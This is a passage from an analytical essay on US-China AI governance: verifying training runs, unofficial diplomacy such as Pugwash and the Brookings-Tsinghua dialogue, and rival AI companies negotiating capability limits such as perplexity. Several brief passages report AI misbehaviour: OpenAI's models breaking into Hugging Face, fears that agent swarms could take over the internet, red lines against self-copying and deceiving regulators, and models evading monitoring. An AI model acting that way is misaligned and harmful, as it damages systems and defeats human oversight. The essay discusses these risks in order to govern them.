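They judge verification and protocols to be easier for rivals to share than infrastructure and evaluations. Verification mostly confirms existing claims, so it reveals little new. A protocol is a written record of what all the participants already know. They add that governments should not avoid the harder areas altogether. They did not try to measure the benefits of cooperating in any of these areas.

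They suggest guarding against back doors by developing verification tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws. This has become more practical since they wrote, because AI models now find unknown flaws in software, as OpenAI's did in July 2026. The same models could also help a cheating party hide a flaw.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) recommends starting with exchanges of methods and joint evaluations, then gradually moving towards accepting each other's results. This fits with Bucknall and colleagues' ranking, despite the apparent conflict, if the joint evaluations begin with harmless abilities. By measuring how often a model invents facts, for example, testers could learn whether their counterparts are competent and honest without testing abilities related to weapons.

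Rivals have also shared safeguards. Bucknall and colleagues write that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic idea of permissive action links, devices that stop anyone from setting off a warhead without authorisation. The early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing anything about the weapons. An AI equivalent might be a common standard for protecting model weights from theft, with each company keeping its own security arrangements secret.

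### An experiment worth copying

The closest counterpart to the Kazakh stations would be a joint test of tools for monitoring AI training. Each country would set aside a few hundred chips at a university. Engineers from the other country would attach instruments that measure power use and traffic between the chips. The hosts would then run a mixture of training and inference (the ordinary use of a finished model) and try to disguise some of the training. The visitors would say what they thought had happened, and then the hosts would show them the logs.

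A training run of known size would serve the same purpose as the calibration explosions. The two teams would swap roles, publish how often each was fooled, and use no commercial models. At $3 an hour per chip, 256 chips would cost about $550,000 a month. The NRDC expected to spend $2.4 million in the first year of its project. Both governments should agree to open their sites on the same day, because the US government kept the Soviets out of Nevada for almost two years after the Americans arrived in Kazakhstan.

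Chip exports offer another chance to practise joint technical work. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a way to locate a chip by measuring how quickly it answers a trusted server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that completes the round trip within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,000 kilometres. The same mechanisms might later serve an international agreement. But US export controls exist to keep chips from China, and Beijing is unlikely to trust a technique it first encounters as a way to enforce them. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, to explain whether its chips had back doors, partly because American politicians wanted to add location tracking. Beijing would be more likely to trust a tool that Chinese engineers had helped to test.

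### Why a training run is easier to hide than an explosion

An underground explosion sends seismic waves through rock for thousands of kilometres, and no government can stop them. Because seismologists understand these waves, they could say how much monitoring was enough to verify a test ban. Cochran cites a 1986 estimate that 40 seismic stations, 25 of them inside the Soviet Union, could verify a ban on tests above one kiloton, even if the Soviets muffled their explosions in caverns.

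Nobody can give a comparable figure for AI. A training run sends out no signal that identifies it. From outside, a data centre training a forbidden model looks much like one serving customers, because both use a lot of electricity and give off heat. As *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains, a government could also split the work among several smaller sites or blur the line between training and inference. Better algorithms make the problem worse, since a given amount of training needs fewer chips each year. Limiting the speed of the connections between chips could block large runs while permitting ordinary use, but this has many drawbacks.

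*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) notes that nuclear inspectors can also swab a wall and find particles of uranium or plutonium from undeclared work. A finished AI training run is harder to detect because it leaves a file that fits on a few disks and logs that someone can delete.

AI inspectors have some advantages over nuclear inspectors. A large training run takes weeks or months, so they have more time to notice it than a nuclear explosion, which is over in a moment. A large run also needs thousands of chips, which only a few companies can make. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests inspecting buildings during construction for hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors do, and using infrared satellite images, news reports and social media to find undeclared sites.

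These methods should work against the largest facilities. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reports that one analysis has shown inspectors could detect a hidden site with computing power equal to 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The analysis did not establish the smallest detectable site, and researchers have barely studied what happens when the owner actively tries to conceal one. Inspectors who find a site still have to prove what its chips were doing.

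### What talks can and cannot reassure about

Where checks are weak, governments have to rely more on what they believe about each other. Patell and Guest consider a hard case, asking whether diplomacy can reassure countries that fear the United States will build AI powerful enough to threaten their survival. They think official and unofficial talks can help. If American officials stress the same peaceful aims for years, that is some evidence of what they want. Talks can also point to benefits that rivals would share, such as cures for diseases. They can provide contacts for negotiating firmer commitments and let Washington find out whether anyone believes its assurances.

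But private assurances are easy to give, and they describe only what officials want now. Patell and Guest stress two reasons those intentions may not last. A country that gained overwhelming power would no longer face the pressures that had made it careful, and its leaders or their aims could change. Continuing talks can partly address changing aims, because each meeting renews the assurance, but they cannot show how a government would behave once nobody could stop it. Other governments would also want to know that the United States had no secret AI systems, which is as hard to prove as the absence of a hidden training run.

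Patell and Guest add that other governments may doubt that such power is possible, or that the United States is about to get it. In that case, partial reassurance may be enough to keep them from doing anything drastic. The trust calculation partly supports this, since a modest improvement in belief can move a government past the threshold if some checking is possible.

A first agreement should probably cover only the largest training runs. Inspectors have a fair chance of detecting cheating on runs that need tens of thousands of the best chips, so the two governments could manage with fairly little trust. They would need much more trust to limit runs that fit in a few ordinary buildings, and nothing in the record of workshops or unilateral gestures suggests that they could build it soon. Limits on these smaller runs should probably wait until engineers from both countries have tested whether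 they can hide some from each other.

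## How unofficial talks reach the people who decide

Suppose engineers from both countries ran that experiment and found that they could hide a training run from each other half the time. The finding would matter only if someone with the power to sign an agreement heard about it and believed it. Practitioners use the word "transfer" for the movement of ideas or relationships from unofficial talks into official decisions. Organisers' largest claims are about transfer, where their evidence is weakest.

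### Routes into government

Some participants advise leaders directly. In July 2023 Henry Kissinger met Xi Jinping in Beijing and, according to *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025), stressed the need for high-level cooperation on AI risks. Few others have such access, and most participants brief former colleagues instead. Founders Pledge, a charity that has funded several US-China dialogues, quotes a retired American official in its guide *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy* as saying that he and others like him "basically debrief over a beer".

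Some participants in unofficial talks take office later. In the 1960s Kissinger went to several of the Pugwash Conferences, the best-known unofficial talks of the Cold War. Through them he was invited to Prague, where in 1967 a Czech participant with links to intelligence told him that Moscow feared a rapprochement between the United States and China. Two years later Kissinger became national security adviser, and he went on to arrange that rapprochement. Founders Pledge doubts that the conversation was decisive, since any competent adviser might have seen the opportunity.

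Participants can also hand over a written proposal. Çuhadar and Dayton describe an Israeli organisation that ran a dialogue on the future of Jerusalem and then lobbied the American mediators before and during the Camp David summit of 2000. The mediators tried some of the organisation's ideas in the negotiations, though the summit failed. Participants can also publish a joint statement and hope that the press and the public will press governments to act.

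Officials use unofficial talks too. They may ask a participant to float an idea to see how the other side reacts before raising it formally. A former American policymaker told Founders Pledge that in 2020, Chinese officials who feared a surprise American attack in the South China Sea raised the alarm through unofficial dialogues. The message reached Pentagon leaders, who telephoned their counterparts to say that no attack was coming. The source is anonymous, but one of those calls, by General Mark Milley, later became public. If one side ever fails to answer the new US-China channel for AI incidents, people who know each other from such dialogues might be the next best way to get a message through.

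### Close to power or free to think

Participants who are close to power can most easily pass ideas from the talks to decision-makers, but they are also the least free to think aloud. Kelman dealt with this by choosing workshop participants who had influence but no authority.

A hypothetical example with invented numbers illustrates why it is sensible to include recently retired officials in unofficial talks. A minister's adviser might have a 50 per cent chance of getting an idea heard at home, but only a 10 per cent chance of coming up with one the government has not already considered. For a professor without connections, the chances might be 5 per cent and 60 per cent. Multiplying each pair gives the adviser a 5 per cent chance of delivering a new idea and the professor a 3 per cent chance. A recently retired official with chances of 25 per cent and 30 per cent would have a 7.5 per cent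 chance, higher than either.

For years, the Soviet government controlled which of its scientists could attend the Pugwash conferences and wanted them to promote its foreign policy. The historian Fabian Lüscher found that they had to persuade Western colleagues that they wanted a compromise without contradicting Moscow so loudly that they lost their places. Chinese participants in today's dialogues often read out prepared statements in the formal sessions and speak more candidly afterwards. Founders Pledge therefore advises donors to pay for good hotels, long dinners and, where the culture allows it, drinks.

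Organisers also tend to keep inviting the same well-connected people. Nearly half of the people Çuhadar and Dayton interviewed worried about these "usual suspects", most of whom favoured peace before they arrived. These regulars probably have little influence on officials who disagree with them.

### Pugwash and the case against missile defence

The Pugwash Conferences are the standard evidence that unofficial talks can change policy. In 1955, a year after fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test hit a Japanese fishing crew, Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and nine other scientists published a manifesto against nuclear weapons. In July 1957, the steel magnate Cyrus Eaton paid for 22 scientists from ten countries to meet at his estate in the Canadian village of Pugwash. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018) explains that the organisers invited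 scientists as individuals and hoped to influence governments, connect scientists and educate the public.

By the early 1960s both superpowers were developing anti-ballistic missiles, which are meant to shoot down incoming nuclear missiles. Some American scientists thought these defences would make everyone less safe by speeding up the arms race, because the simplest way to beat a defence is to build more missiles than it can stop. If one side can intercept 200 missiles, the other can restore its position by building 200 more.

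Defences could also make a crisis more dangerous. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles and can intercept 200. A side that strikes first and destroys 850 of the enemy's missiles can intercept the remaining 150, but if it waits, it may face all 1,000. Both sides would therefore have a reason to strike first. Without defences, the 150 surviving missiles would be enough to destroy the attacker's cities, so striking first would gain nothing.

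The Americans Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann argued for limits on missile defenses at a Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, in January 1964. Eight years later, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each country to two defended sites. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista argued in *Unarmed Forces* (1999) that Pugwash scientists had helped persuade the Soviet leadership to accept limits. Abrams (2001) reviewed the book and praised its sources and its care in testing other explanations. Rani Martin's *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* (2022) examined Evangelista's argument step by step.

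| Step | Best evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| American scientists developed the argument | They brought it to Pugwash in 1964 | None, but it means that Pugwash did not produce the idea |
| Soviet scientists came to accept it | Two Americans met Mikhail Millionshchikov before and after he changed his mind | Few records exist of what other Soviet scientists thought |
| They told Soviet leaders | They had the access, and leaders were watching Pugwash | Almost no record of what they said |
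| Leaders agreed to limits because of it | Soviet officials used the argument in public and in private | Leaders had other reasons to agree |

### From the conference to the Kremlin

Millionshchikov was a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences and led the Soviet delegation. Accounts of his views vary, but suggest that he was deeply sceptical in January 1964 and more sympathetic later that year. In between, he met American scientists informally. Evangelista thinks such smaller meetings persuaded Soviet scientists more than the main conferences did, although they could hardly have happened without the conferences. *Arms Control Physics* (von Hippel, 1989) names Lev Artsimovich, who ran the Soviet fusion programme, as a second convert. Von Hippel worked closely with Soviet scientists in the 1980s and had reason to think well of such contacts, but nothing in the record contradicts him.

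The Soviet scientists might have changed their minds without the meetings. They could read American journals, though the articles were written from the standpoint of American interests. Andrei Sakharov, who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb and never attended Pugwash, reached the same conclusion on his own. Evangelista fairly regards people like Sakharov as unusually independent, and the meetings probably did matter for the other scientists.

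There is much less evidence of what the scientists told the Soviet leadership. Millionshchikov and others had personal and institutional connections to Leonid Brezhnev, the party leader, and to the government's arms control commission. Evangelista found examples of official interest in their work. At a Pugwash conference in 1967, a leading Soviet scientist argued for limits and a Soviet military official argued against them, and political leaders learned of the dispute. Soviet officials attended a smaller Soviet-American meeting that December. One Soviet participant was a KGB agent who may have reported to the leadership.

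There is very little evidence of a Pugwash scientist appealing directly to a leader. One direct appeal that historians do have is Sakharov's letter of July 1967, which urged the Soviet leadership to accept limits on missile defences. A month earlier, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, had told President Johnson at a summit that defending one's own country was moral. So if Pugwash scientists did argue for limits to their leaders after 1964, they had not persuaded them by mid-1967. But by 1970 Moscow wanted a treaty that limited only missile defences.

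Soviet leaders had other reasons to change their minds in those three years. Their own defence projects were going badly, and if their technical advisers had told them that a useful system was impossible, they would have given up almost nothing by accepting a ban. Brezhnev and Kosygin also badly wanted an arms control agreement of some kind. Martin thinks this wish would not have been enough to change their minds if they still believed in the technology, but could easily have been enough if they did not, and considers the two possibilities about equally likely. The scientists' argument was crucial if the leaders still believed in the technology, and otherwise made no difference.

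Martin gives less attention to the American programme. In August 1969 the US Senate narrowly approved a defence system, which Nixon saw as his main bargaining chip. Soviet leaders who doubted their own engineers may have respected American ones. They could also have heard the stability argument from American officials, who made it before and during the formal negotiations.

The last step, showing that leaders needed to hear the argument, is therefore the weakest. The missing record of conversations matters less, because Soviet archives are incomplete and well-connected scientists with strong views would probably have voiced them. Even a perfect record of those conversations would not show this need.

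Rough numbers make the size of the doubt easier to see. Suppose there was a 90 per cent chance that the meetings changed the Soviet scientists' minds and a 70 per cent chance that those scientists then got the argument to the leadership. Martin gives even odds that the leaders would have agreed without it, so the chance that Pugwash helped to cause the Soviet decision is about 32 per cent. The first two figures are guesses. One reader objected that Martin calls the case a big win for unofficial diplomacy despite those even odds. Still, a one-in-three chance of helping to bring about a major nuclear treaty is an excellent result for some conferences.

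The treaty did less than its supporters hoped. Martin thinks it had little direct effect on the arms race, because neither country was about to build a large defence system and the Soviet stockpile of warheads kept growing. But it made later agreements easier by showing that both governments accepted, at least outwardly, the same ideas about deterrence. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002.

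### What happens to ordinary dialogues

Pugwash lasted for decades and included some of the best-connected scientists in the Soviet Union. Most unofficial talks have neither advantage. *Assessing transfer from track two diplomacy* (Çuhadar, 2009) compares four Israeli-Palestinian initiatives on water and on Jerusalem. The initiatives relied mostly on recruiting influential people, and they were more successful at helping the official negotiators work together than at changing what the two sides agreed.

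Çuhadar found one clear case in which unofficial talks affected the outcome. In that case, the organisers had planned the transfer well, and two conditions outside organisers' control also held: the negotiators were open to outside information, and leaders were politically willing.

Transfer also failed when only one side's negotiators absorbed the ideas and people from an unofficial dialogue, because they then arrived with proposals the other side had never seen. This is a serious risk for AI talks, because a Chinese research centre that works for the Foreign Ministry has an established route for its reports, while an American think tank has to find an official with time to read them.

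Çuhadar and Dayton found that transfer worked best when dialogue organisers contacted the official negotiators directly, or when participants joined the negotiating team, often as advisers. Yet most of the organisers they interviewed had only vague ideas about how their participants would influence anybody. Few tried to learn how official decisions were made. Some said that competition for donors' money discouraged them from working together.

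Researchers have trouble measuring the effects of unofficial talks. de Vries and Maoz, in *Tracking for peace*, note that few people have examined how the Israeli-Palestinian meetings affected politics. Paffenholz (2023), in *Transfer from Track Two Peacebuilding to Track One Peacemaking*, a study of the wars in Yemen and Syria, includes an appendix on the difficulties of tracking transfer from unofficial to official talks. Files stay secret, ideas reach a minister from several sources, and participants remember their own contributions best. Kraft and colleagues distinguish direct influence on a policy from influence on the climate of opinion in which governments make it. They think Pugwash arguably influenced the climate of opinion and may have influenced policy directly.

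Statistics have not settled how much unofficial talks help. The political scientist Tobias Böhmelt estimated that official mediation combined with unofficial talks was about 1.2 times as effective as official mediation alone. The charity Founders Pledge calls this weak evidence, even though it supports the case for the charity's own grants. Organisers choose which conflicts to hold talks on, and if they prefer those that are already easing, the talks will look useful even if they do nothing.

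Case studies have the opposite fault, because people write them about successes. A historian of arms control raised this with Martin, who replied that the aim was to find out how much good unofficial talks could do at their best. That is reasonable if a few great successes account for most of the benefit. But studying successes doesn't show a donor how many failures to expect for each one, and nobody has counted the failures.

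### Brookings and Tsinghua

The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue on AI and national security grew out of a conference at Tsinghua in July 2019. According to Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), people from Brookings asked the chair of CISS at Tsinghua, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, whether the two institutions could hold US-China talks on the subject. By June 2026 they had held 14 rounds (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, 2026).

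Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue at Brookings, said the two teams published nothing for the first few years. Before the first rounds, he said, each team wrote memos explaining how it thought AI systems could fail. The memos were meant to weaken a common argument for racing, which is that the other side does not understand the dangers and will cut corners anyway.

Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford's Hoover Institution wrote scenarios in which an AI-enabled weapon caused an accident, without indicating whose weapon it was. At in-person meetings, the teams sometimes put Americans and Chinese on the same side of a war game. Schneider noticed that the scenarios each country proposed showed what it feared most.

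They also compiled a glossary, encouraged by one on nuclear terms that the five permanent members of the UN Security Council had finished in 2022 after ten difficult years. They began with six terms, such as "autonomous weapons systems", and compared the definitions that their governments' agencies already used, without trying to agree on a single definition for each.

This work should have made the first official talks easier. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, published in April 2024, says one reason the teams worked discreetly was to help the governments gain confidence in dealing with each other directly. The governments met in Geneva a month later with badly matched delegations. Ryan Hass, who directs Brookings' China centre, called the meeting "shambolic" in a conversation Brookings published in 2026, and said the two sides had arrived with different expectations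 about the agenda. By then, experts from both countries had spent more than four years in unofficial talks learning what each side wanted to discuss, but the governments either didn't ask them or didn't listen.

### The statement on nuclear weapons

The dialogue's best claim to influence is the November 2024 statement by Biden and Xi on human control of nuclear weapons. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon policy chief who led the American team, said the dialogue had identified this as an area of agreement, one that "we're proud to say" the presidents had endorsed. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* goes further and says five years of the dialogue laid the groundwork for the decision.

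The timing is consistent with the dialogue having influenced the leaders. Seven months before they met, the April 2024 article reported a common understanding among the experts that humans must keep control of the final decision to use nuclear weapons. It was also new for Beijing to say so, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2024). The dialogue had good connections on both sides, since Kahl had served in the Biden administration and CISS does research for Chinese ministries.

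But Washington did not need the dialogue for this idea. Digital Watch's *Biden and Xi reach agreement to restrict AI in nuclear weapons decisions* notes that the United States had long held that AI should not replace human judgement in such decisions. In May 2024 a State Department official publicly urged China and Russia to make the same commitment, so the Chinese leadership could have learned of the proposal from American diplomats or press reports.

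Beijing may not have needed much persuading either. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argue that each government already had its own reasons to keep AI from controlling nuclear weapons, and that the two sides negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, similarly said that neither country had seemed about to hand control of its nuclear weapons to AI, though he called the principle "a good place to start", according to The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won't give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024).

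China had reportedly resisted any talks on nuclear arms for months, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*. That counts against the account above, because something made Xi willing to say this much. The unofficial dialogue may have helped by showing Chinese officials that the sentence was harmless and that Americans would not use it to demand more. That would be useful, but a smaller contribution than laying the groundwork for the policy.

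Nobody has published evidence that would settle the matter, such as a Chinese official's account or a memo from CISS to a ministry. The evidence on Pugwash is better in one respect, because witnesses saw Millionshchikov change his mind. No comparable account shows what the Chinese experts or their government thought about nuclear decisions before 2019. Governments also keep what Edelman called "total deniability", so they don't have to say where an idea came from.

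Xiao Qian, who joined the dialogue at the start, makes more modest claims for it than its American backers do. She said in 2025 that it had achieved its original aims of opening a channel and building understanding among the experts, but that tension between the two countries had limited its progress. These points are well documented. Xiao had also called for better communication about AI incidents months before the governments agreed on a channel. American scholars had published similar proposals in 2024, so her call may not have led to the agreement.

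### Scientists who go public

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) rely mainly on publicity. They bring together senior scientists from China and the West, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, who then sign joint statements. The first statement, from Ditchley Park in England in 2023, called for coordinated international action on AI risks. The second, from Beijing in March 2024, proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross. According to *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, these red lines included an AI system copying itself without human approval and deceiving regulators.

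Politicians in each country often suspect that warnings about AI are a foreign trick to slow them down. A joint statement signed by leading scientists from both countries makes that suspicion harder to maintain, which a private briefing cannot do. Founders Pledge makes this argument, but it is not neutral, because it recommends funding the organisation that oversees IDAIS.

A signed statement also commits only the people who signed it. The Beijing statement drew a line against AI systems that could carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on their own. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, nobody was required to decide whether the models had crossed that line.

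There is little evidence that the scientists' statements have changed any government's policy. They have given diplomats and journalists a shared vocabulary, and some signatories advise their governments. But the most visible recent official response to public warnings was China's complaint about "fear-mongering". It came after American companies called for a slowdown, and the scientists' statements did not prevent it.

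Private access may matter more in China than publicity. Evangelista argued that the concentration of power in Moscow helped the Pugwash scientists, because once they had convinced the party leader, the military could not easily block the decision. Power in Beijing has become more centralised under Xi, so one well-placed adviser might achieve more than a public letter with a hundred signatures. But centralisation also means that if the few people Xi listens to are not interested, a Chinese scientist has no one else to approach, whereas an American scientist can try Congress, the press or the next administration.

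### Propaganda, or a substitute for action

Western critics accused Pugwash of serving Moscow. One Reagan administration official called its leaders "an unwitting tool of the Kremlin, if not worse". The critics had some grounds, since the Soviet government hoped to use the conferences for propaganda, and the organisers broke with Eaton, their first sponsor, partly because Americans considered him pro-Soviet.

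The propaganda effort may still have helped ideas from the talks reach decision-makers. Because Moscow wanted to control its delegation, officials monitored the meetings and so read American arguments they might otherwise have ignored. An official who took part in a recent US-China dialogue on AI and biology sees the same benefit in having Chinese intelligence officers in the room. He said he wanted to pass on information, and that it was "faster if they write a report".

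False information can reach decision-makers the same way. Chinese delegates at an unofficial dialogue on nuclear weapons assured Americans that Beijing would not make nuclear threats over Taiwan, and no one there could check this. A delegate could also exaggerate what Chinese AI can do and so speed up the AI race. Founders Pledge advises organisers to question their own team after each meeting about what it heard, ask for evidence, and label unsupported claims in any briefing. Comparing several dialogues would also help, but organisers rarely do it.

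Other critics think the talks let governments look responsible without doing anything, because governments can point to a respectable dialogue whenever someone asks what they are doing about a risk. Organisers can also lose sight of when to stop. Joseph Rotblat, who ran Pugwash for its first 16 years, wrote in 1958 that the fact of meeting was as important as the subjects discussed, and an organiser who believes that has little reason to end the talks.

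Unofficial talks mostly did not take the place of official ones, because officials would not have met anyway. The US and Chinese governments' AI talks stopped for two years after Geneva, while the Brookings-Tsinghua teams went on meeting. The unofficial talks were also fairly inexpensive. Founders Pledge puts the usual cost of a session at $100,000 to $300,000, so 14 rounds would have cost between $1.4 million and $4.2 million, or less if the online ones were cheaper.

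The risk is greater now that official talks have resumed, because governments could leave hard subjects, such as limits on training, to the scholars indefinitely and discuss only the easy ones themselves. Organisers can guard against this by asking each government, before a round begins, which official will receive the results and when that official will reply. If neither government will name anyone after two or three rounds, the organisers should tell their donors and take the proposal to a legislature or the press instead.

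## Talks among rival AI companies

If neither government will take up a proposal, the companies that build the models could still act on it. Their executives can slow a training run without a treaty, and several said in 2026 that they would like to. A mediator between them has to deal with American antitrust law, which can make it illegal for competitors to agree on the kind of restraint that governments are free to negotiate.

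### How companies differ from governments

A company that delays a model can lose customers within weeks, and it needs investors to pay for its next model. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported in late September that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. Altman had just said that the company would put off selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". Anthropic went ahead with its share sale and warned prospective investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Because of that warning, Anthropic could more easily defend a delay to investors, though they could still sell their shares.

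Courts matter more to companies than to states. Argentina could ignore the Beagle Channel ruling, but a company that breaks a contract can expect to pay damages. That makes promises between companies more credible, as long as the contract is legal. Courts will not enforce an agreement that violates antitrust law, and they can punish everyone who signed it.

Companies also lose staff to one another. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, cites a report that Meta lured one engineer away from Apple with more than $200 million. Amodei has tried to use this competition to spread good practice. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He says those companies then became much more interested in the practices. This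 is his own account and it flatters his company, but the mechanism is plausible.

Staff turnover also makes cheating harder to hide. A researcher who knows about a secret training run at one American company may soon be working for its rival, whereas a Chinese weapons designer cannot simply resign and take a job at Los Alamos. Confidentiality agreements would stop some people from talking, but probably not all.

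Finally, a government can overrule a company. Washington held back American models in the summer of 2026, and it could also undermine a slowdown by giving contracts to whichever company refused to join. On 29 September Trump brought industry leaders to the White House, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a one-page Accord on Super Intelligence, which he called "morally binding". It provides for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight, but not for a slowdown. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety. A president can get rivals to sign an agreement much faster than a mediator can, but the companies committed to little in this one.

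### What the companies have proposed

In June 2026 Anthropic came close to a conditional promise when it wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers "also did so in a verifiable manner" (quoted in Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). Anthropic did not name those developers or say how many would be enough.

The statement "Pacing the Frontier" followed in July, after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that the signers wanted the US government to back an international effort to build tools for controlling the speed of automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to stop. Amodei signed, as did Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta's AI division. Two nonprofits, Guidelight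 AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the statement. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

The signers disagreed about what they had signed. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred having a plan to panicking. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted the companies to design the mechanism themselves before the government stepped in. They could all sign because the text committed them only to wanting the tools. A 2023 open letter had asked for much more, a six-month pause. Felstead notes that tens of thousands of people signed it, but no company paused.

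Amodei went further on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents as badly behaved as the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet. His plan had three steps:

- Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone.
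- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favourably the same day, but none of them had agreed with Amodei on how much to slow down or how to measure it.

In his November essay, Amodei rejected a general pause and instead outlined a law that would, among other things, make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published the company's *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Altman and Brockman wanted companies to agree on these limits and to have safeguards in place before each step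 up in capability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). By then the two companies broadly agreed that there should be a limit and were discussing its form.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Rival AI companies already work together through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. The Forum funds independent safety research, and in March 2025 its members announced an agreement to share information. Felstead found very few public details of how the sharing works.

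The best-documented use of the Forum is against outsiders. In April 2026, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported that the three companies were using it to detect "adversarial distillation", in which someone collects a model's answers in bulk and trains a cheaper model on them. Copying may spread dangerous abilities, but it also takes customers from all three companies, so they had a commercial reason to cooperate. That makes their cooperation weak evidence that they would restrain each other.

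OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only models they had already released. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that they may have feared regulators' scrutiny if they went further. The Forum would be a useful place to compare such tests, but a poor mediator between its members and anyone else, because Felstead's 2025 list of members includes neither Musk's company nor any Chinese one.

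### Negotiating over a yardstick

A shared limit on capability needs a unit. In November Pachocki proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model reads enormous amounts of text and learns to predict each next piece. It assigns a probability *p* to the piece that actually follows. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as unsure as someone choosing among 10 equally likely options. Its loss is about 2.30, compared with 2.08 for a better model with a perplexity of 8.

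*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes Pachocki's idea that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. No company would cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. Pachocki also published OpenAI's figures, going back to GPT-3.5. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his admission that this "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand". A staff member at METR, which evaluates AI models, thought perplexity was a much better basis for limits than computing power alone, because companies keep getting more out of each chip.

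Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. He published Anthropic's loss curve in return, offered to collaborate, and gave three objections to relying on the measure. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, lists the objections with his figures.

Loss does not measure what a model learns in reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which it practises tasks and is rewarded for succeeding. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scores 127 on a combined measure of overall ability and o1 scores 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3, yet scores 137 to o3's 149. A limit on how low loss could go would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

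Kaplan also thinks a company could change its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model, with almost no downside. A cap on only pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that depart from what people intended. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would also measure a model's ability after all training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

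This exchange resembled the opening of a good negotiation. Pachocki gave something away before asking for anything, and Kaplan reciprocated within about two weeks. But the choice of measure also determines which company has to stop first. A cap on loss would favor a company that gets most of its progress from reinforcement learning over one that relies on larger pretraining runs. Governments have made serious mistakes in choosing what to limit. The 1972 agreement on offensive missiles counted launchers, and both superpowers responded by putting several warheads on each missile.

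The form of the limit matters as much as the unit. Suppose one company is six months ahead of another. If both must stop at a fixed level of capability, the follower catches up six months after the leader stops. If both must wait 90 days between models, the follower stays six months behind. So a leader will tend to prefer waiting periods and a follower fixed levels, and both can sincerely defend their preference on safety grounds.

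A mediator could narrow the gap by asking each company to say privately which of the same dozen released models a sensible limit should have held back. The mediator would then check which combination of measures best matched those answers. No company would reveal anything about a future model, and the case of GPT-4.5 and o3 would come up early. The companies would also need to measure perplexity on the same text, which no model had seen in training, because figures based on different texts are not comparable. A neutral party could hold that text.

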